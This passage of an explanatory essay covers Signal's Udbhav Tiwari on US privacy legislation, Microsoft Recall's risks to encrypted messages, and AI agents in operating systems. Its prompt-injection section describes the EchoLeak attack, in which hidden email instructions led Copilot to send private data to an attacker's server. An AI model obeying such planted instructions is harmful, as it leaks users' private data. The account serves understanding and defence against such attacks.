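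He also defended inferences about sensitive subjects, because health services can use AI to work out which people need help because they lack good food or internet access. This is a good argument against banning all such inferences, but Calo only wanted the law to give them the same protection as sensitive facts that companies collect directly. Tiwari likewise asked for rules on sensitive data to cover what AI infers. A health service could still make useful inferences under such rules, with safeguards.

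Reed's approach is difficult to apply because people often don't know who has harmed them. Cantwell described a Seattle man whose car insurance rose by 21% because his car had collected details of his driving without his knowledge, and data brokers had passed them to his insurer. A rule against harmful uses would help him only if he or a regulator discovered the connection, while a limit on collection could have stopped the data from leaving the car.

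Reed's objection about small businesses is stronger. The American Privacy Rights Act exempted them, apparently to help them, but they might therefore not benefit from the part of the bill that replaced state laws. A bicycle shop with customers in five states might have to follow several sets of rules while Google followed one. Reed preferred to include small firms and give them simpler ways to comply.

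Cruz also supported a national standard but opposed this bill. He said it gave too much power to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, and that its civil rights rules for algorithms would let officials police speech. He also thought large companies could comply more easily than small ones. This last point has some support, since Reed cited Google's statement that it had spent "hundreds of years of human time" complying with Europe's privacy law. The point about speech is weaker, because Kak described a right to opt out of automated decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and healthcare, which has little to do with what people may say.

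Cruz's alternative was to give people control over their data and enough information to make choices in the market. This approach is close to the reliance on consent that Tiwari and Kak said had failed.

### No federal law by December 2026

Two weeks before Tiwari testified, the House Energy and Commerce Committee cancelled a planned vote on the American Privacy Rights Act, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Quinlan (2026), in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, quotes a privacy lawyer who said that some past bills failed partly because lawmakers from California and other states did not want to lose their states' privacy laws. In his testimony, Tiwari wrote that Mozilla supported both strong state laws and a strong federal standard, but did not say which should prevail when they conflict.

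The SECURE Data Act has revived the same dispute. It would let people delete and correct their data and opt out of targeted advertising and the sale of their data. Companies would need permission to process sensitive data. The bill would also override related state laws, and individuals could not sue companies under it. At the June 2026 hearing that Roll Call covered, Republicans said businesses needed one set of rules in place of laws in 22 states. Democrats replied that the bill would take away stronger protections, such as Californians' ability to delete their data from all brokers with one request. Some Republicans also had doubts about consent, including Representative Cliff Bentz, who said he often scrolls quickly through privacy policies and clicks "yes".

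By late September, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the privacy association IAPP told Quinlan that the chance of a general consumer privacy law passing in 2026 was "vanishingly small". States have continued to pass their own general privacy laws. Those in Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alabama take effect in 2027, and a broader one in Vermont takes effect in 2028.

Congress has made more progress on children's data. House members reached a deal in June on an internet safety bill with privacy and data broker provisions, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026). Representative April McClain Delaney introduced a privacy bill on 3 December that was also narrower than the law Tiwari wanted. Her office's *Representative April McClain Delaney Introduces Bill to Strengthen Privacy Protections* (2026) describes it as a way to hold the Trump administration accountable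 for its handling of Americans' personal data. The SECURE Data Act will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

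## AI agents inside the operating system

The privacy law Tiwari wanted would mostly restrain companies that collect data on their servers, while his third argument is about people's own computers and phones. Signal has to run on operating systems that Microsoft, Google and Apple control, and Tiwari thinks the AI agents these companies are adding to them will undo the privacy of the apps on the device.

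He made this argument at length in *AI Agent, AI Spy*, a talk he gave with Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, on 29 December 2025 at the Chaos Communication Congress, an annual hackers' conference in Germany. According to the transcript in Learning Library's *Velvet Glove Coup*, Whittaker explained what agents are, why they fail and what should happen next, while Tiwari covered Recall and how attackers can hijack agents.

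Whittaker started with two old ideas from computer science, that an agent has to sense its surroundings and that it acts without asking for confirmation. On a computer, the surroundings are the user's emails, chats and files. The agent collects what it can from the screen and other apps, a model works out what to do next, and the agent does it and looks again. Booking a trip from Paris to Berlin might take hundreds of requests to a calendar, a bank and an airline. If the agent asked permission for each one, it would save the user little or no work.

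She slightly overstated the conflict with consent, because an agent could search for flights freely and ask permission only before paying. But that would protect the user's money better than their privacy, since the agent would already have read the calendar to choose the dates.

### How Recall captures a Signal message

Recall, Tiwari's main example, does only the first part of this loop, watching the screen but taking no actions. Microsoft announced it on 20 May 2024 for Copilot+ PCs, which have a special chip for running AI models.

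Recall takes a screenshot every few seconds. Software on the computer recognises the text in it, and Recall saves the screenshot and the text in a database, along with details such as the window's title and how long the user spent in the app. The user can later search the database in ordinary language. In Tiwari's example, someone half remembers that Alice recommended a restaurant, possibly Korean, and Recall finds the screenshot that includes the restaurant's name.

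Suppose Alice sent that name over Signal. Signal has to display it as ordinary text so her friend can read it, and Recall takes a screenshot of that text. This creates a second copy of the message that Signal can't delete, even though nobody has broken the encryption. The copy would remain even if Alice had set the message to disappear after an hour. Nobody asked for Alice's consent, though her friend may have agreed to use Recall.

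Tiwari and Whittaker claimed in the abstract for their talk that this kind of surveillance makes end-to-end encryption "effectively useless". That goes too far, since encryption still protects Alice's message on its way to her friend. The danger is that someone could get into her friend's computer, where one database may hold the message along with bank details and medical letters. Chalmers' *Signal and the fight for private communication* reports that Tiwari called such a database a "honeypot" at a Swedish security conference.

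The first version of Recall was an easy target because it didn't encrypt its database. In *Stealing everything you’ve ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC*, Willison (2024) quotes a test with ordinary data-stealing malware. Microsoft's security software detected the malware but took more than ten minutes to deal with it, and by then the malware had already stolen the Recall data.

### Signal's countermeasure

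Windows lets an app mark its window as protected, so that the window appears blank in screenshots. Video services use this to stop subscribers from recording films. In May 2025 Signal began using it by default on Windows 11 to hide chats from Recall, as Signal developer Joshua Lund announced in *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (2025).

Recall automatically skipped private browsing windows, but Microsoft had given developers no dedicated way to exclude a messaging app, so Signal used a tool meant for films. Users could exclude an app themselves, but that only helps people who know about Recall and remember to do it.

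The block also stops users from taking a screenshot of their own chat or sharing the window in a video call unless they first turn it off. Tiwari said it makes life hard for disabled people who use screen readers, which read out the text on a screen. Lund was more cautious and wrote that some of this software may not work correctly. A blind user can turn the block off with a few clicks and a confirmation, but then loses the protection against Recall.

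Signal's setting doesn't protect messages on other people's devices either. If a user keeps it on but a friend turns it off, Recall can still record the user's messages on the friend's computer. Tiwari also warned that a Windows update or malware could defeat the setting. He told the Swedish conference that it was "not an ideal solution", but that until regulators act, millions of users can't be expected to understand what Recall might capture.

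### Microsoft's redesign

Microsoft put Recall on hold in June 2024 and released a new version in April 2025. Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) describes the changes. Recall is now off unless the user turns it on, and users can remove it entirely. They have to identify themselves with Windows Hello, usually by face or fingerprint, before they can search. Recall encrypts the screenshots and keeps the keys in a part of the computer's memory that even an administrator can't read. It tries to filter out passwords and card numbers, and doesn't send the screenshots to Microsoft.

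Tiwari accepted that these changes make it almost impossible to get the data from an encrypted computer that is switched off. But he complained that once the owner has logged in and unlocked Recall, malware running under the same account would need only slight extra effort to take what the owner can see.

A few months later, the security researcher Alexander Hagenah produced evidence for this. He had exposed the weakness of Recall's first version, and in March 2026 he reported to Microsoft that he could still extract Recall's contents from an ordinary user account. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*, he didn't break the encryption, which he considers sound. His tool waits for the user to unlock Recall and then collects the data from a less protected program that displays it.

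Microsoft closed the case on 3 April, saying that this was within Recall's documented design. According to Windows Central's *The vault is solid, the delivery truck is not*, it told reporters that a time limit on each unlocking and a cap on repeated requests reduce the damage. Thurrott's *Microsoft Denies a New Recall Security Vulnerability Claim* sides with Microsoft, arguing that Recall protects data exactly as Microsoft had always claimed.

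Microsoft has a point, since malware that runs under a user's account can already take screenshots. But it would capture only what the user opens from then on. With Recall, it may also get weeks or months of past activity, depending on how long the user keeps that history. Microsoft had also advertised the design as restricting malware that tries to "ride along" when a user logs in, which is more or less what Hagenah's tool does, so Tiwari was right on this point.

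### On-device processing again

Recall processes everything on the user's own computer, an approach Tiwari recommended to senators in 2024 as a way to protect privacy. He hasn't contradicted himself, but the two cases need to be considered separately.

Firefox's local translation processes only the page the user needs translated. Recall records most of what appears on the screen in case the user wants it later. The main threat to that record is someone getting into the computer, which local processing doesn't prevent. Data minimisation explains the difference between the two better than where the model runs. Lund added that a local model with enough permissions could scan someone's documents and build a profile for targeted advertising.

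Agents may not run entirely on the device. Whittaker told the conference that the most capable models were too large to run on personal computers. Bowden (2026) writes in *Windows 11's Hybrid Intelligence features will breathe new life into Copilot+ PCs* that Microsoft's newer Windows features can run locally or in the cloud. In *Privacy Is Either for Everyone*, an interview with the law professor Paul Nemitz, Tiwari said it was still an open question where agents' data would be kept and whether agents could work with end-to-end encryption at all.

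In the same interview he compared AI in operating systems to client-side scanning, in which a device checks messages before the app encrypts them. Both read messages where encryption can't protect them. But the comparison makes Recall sound more sinister than it is, because client-side scanning is meant to report people, whereas Recall's data should stay on the computer unless someone steals it.

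### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is a further danger when an agent can act. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as white text on a white web page, and the agent may obey them. An ordinary program keeps its commands separate from the documents it opens, but a language model receives the user's request and the document as one stream of text and can't reliably tell which parts are instructions.

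How much this matters depends on what the agent can access. A chatbot that can see only one web page might produce a misleading summary, while an agent with access to the user's files and email could send those files to a stranger.

Tiwari's clearest example was EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The attacker sent the victim an email containing hidden instructions, and the victim didn't have to open the email. When the victim later asked Copilot to summarise their unread emails, Copilot retrieved the attacker's message. The hidden instructions could then make Copilot send private data to the attacker's server.

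A company can block a trick like this one, but attackers can look for another. Tiwari said the large AI laboratories had all admitted they couldn't currently fix the underlying problem, and he expected such attacks to remain possible without a radical change in how these systems work.

The defences Microsoft announced in October 2026 are mostly meant to limit the damage. In the announcement reposted as *Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence* (2026), the company said its "execution containers", which let an organisation decide what an agent can access, were ready for general use. Windows also gives agents their own identities, so IT staff can tell an agent's actions from an employee's. Tools for setting some of these policies across a whole company were due "soon", according to Millward (2026), in *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy*.

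If a firm confines an agent to a folder of expense claims, instructions that an attacker hides in a receipt can't make it leak anyone's Signal messages, because it can't reach them. They could still make it approve a false claim or reveal what is in the folder. Confining the agent makes it safer, but also limits what it can do. Whittaker had already raised this objection to sandboxes, saying that an agent that can see only email is safer but isn't the general assistant that companies advertise. A narrow agent would be good enough for many office jobs. The problem is harder for someone at home who wants one assistant for everything and has no IT department to set limits.

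### Thirty steps at 95%

Whittaker had another argument, which she said gets the attention of venture capitalists when privacy doesn't. Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 95% of the time, and the task takes 30 steps. If a single mistake ruins the task, the chance of success is 0.95 multiplied by itself 30 times:

0.95^30 ≈ 0.21

So an agent that seems reliable at each step would fail almost four times out of five.

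The arithmetic is correct, but the result holds only if errors are independent and the agent never recovers from one. Errors often cluster. An agent may fail on one airline's website and do fine on the rest. If all its errors fell in the same 5% of tasks, it would complete the other 95%. If errors are independent but the agent notices and corrects half of them, the error rate per step falls to 2.5% and the chance of success rises to 0.975^30, or about 47%. If it corrects nine out of ten, the chance is about 86%.

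Whittaker cited a test in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University simulated a company and gave agents office work. The best models failed about 70% of the tasks. One agent couldn't find the colleague it was supposed to message, so it tried to give another employee that colleague's name.

Those results are now out of date. By late 2026 the strongest agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and such tasks usually involve far more than 30 steps. These agents must either make far fewer mistakes than Whittaker assumed or be good at correcting them. Software is a favourable case because an agent can run a program to see whether it works, but it can't run a similar test to check that an email is going to the right person.

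Tiwari's privacy argument applies even to reliable agents. If anything, better agents make it more pressing, because people will give more access to an assistant that works.

### Keeping agents out of apps

In Learning Library's transcript, Whittaker compared the remedies to tourniquets, which keep a patient alive until someone can treat the wound. She wanted operating system companies to stop deploying agents recklessly, though she admitted that Signal could do little more than plead with them. She also wanted agents to stay out of every app unless its developer had explicitly let them in with a signed file declaring the app compatible. Finally, she wanted better technical documentation and a log showing users in plain language what an agent is doing, for example that it has read a budget file or captured the screen.

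The abstract for the talk also proposes that users should be able to grant or refuse AI access app by app, and that the law should protect researchers who look for flaws in these systems. Recall is good evidence for the second proposal, since Microsoft redesigned it after researchers such as Hagenah showed how weak it was. At the Swedish conference, Tiwari also asked for regulation requiring operating system companies to respect an app's privacy choices.

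The log is probably the weakest remedy. In *AI Agent, AI Spy*, a very sympathetic response from the non-profit Internet Safety Labs, LeVasseur (2026) doubts that transparency will help much when agents behave unpredictably, and fears a flood of disclosures worse than today's privacy policies. If an agent made hundreds of requests to book a trip, few people would read the log. It could still help an investigator afterwards, but too late to prevent any data theft.

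Keeping agents out by default would do more, and it would have protected Signal's users without the trick borrowed from films. But such a rule could also block useful agents. In *Microsoft shows off new Windows software, revamped for agentic AI*, Herrera (2026) reports that Microsoft's head of Copilot, Jacob Andreou, described an agent that finds all the files someone needs for their taxes, wherever they are on the laptop, without using the cloud. An agent that can operate any app could also help people who find a mouse or keyboard difficult to use. If developers had the final say, a blind user might be unable to have an agent read their messages aloud, and a large shop could block any agent that compared its prices with a rival's.

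The best version of the rule would therefore keep agents out of sensitive apps by default and let the user overrule the developer. Signal's screenshot block already works this way. Microsoft promised in October that Copilot will act on a PC only "with your permission", which addresses user consent. Signal wants developers to have some control too, because users may not realise what they are agreeing to.

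### Tiwari's forecast for 2026

Tiwari told the conference that nobody could yet buy a Windows laptop and find an agentic system already running when they switched it on. He was "reasonably certain" that this would be possible by the next Congress, at the end of December 2026, because Microsoft was already testing it. He added that Google and Apple had shown similar plans. On 4 June 2026, he returned to Signal's experience of AI and data protection in a talk called *Signal and the Platformization of Surveillance*.

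For part of the year, Microsoft seemed to be pulling back from AI in Windows. After users complained, it scaled back Copilot in Windows 11 and placed Recall under review, according to Windows Central. Then on 7 October it announced that it was building agents into Windows. Copilot would be able to use local files and information about the user's recent activity, move files and change settings, as Nová explains in *Copilot toho zvládne víc, poradí si i s místními soubory*.

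New Copilot+ PCs were due to ship from 16 October, but Microsoft said only that the new Copilot features would arrive "in the coming months", as Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft Touts ‘Hybrid Intelligence,’ Agent Security Push And New AI PCs*. On 18 November, Microsoft was still using a video of Copilot repairing a Windows fault to preview what Copilot could soon do, according to Allan (2026) in *'Hey Copilot, Outlook.com isn't working. Can you fix that?'*.

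Tiwari was right about Microsoft's direction. Taken literally, his forecast is probably a few months early, and Copilot won't quite be an agent that works without the owner doing anything, because it needs permission.
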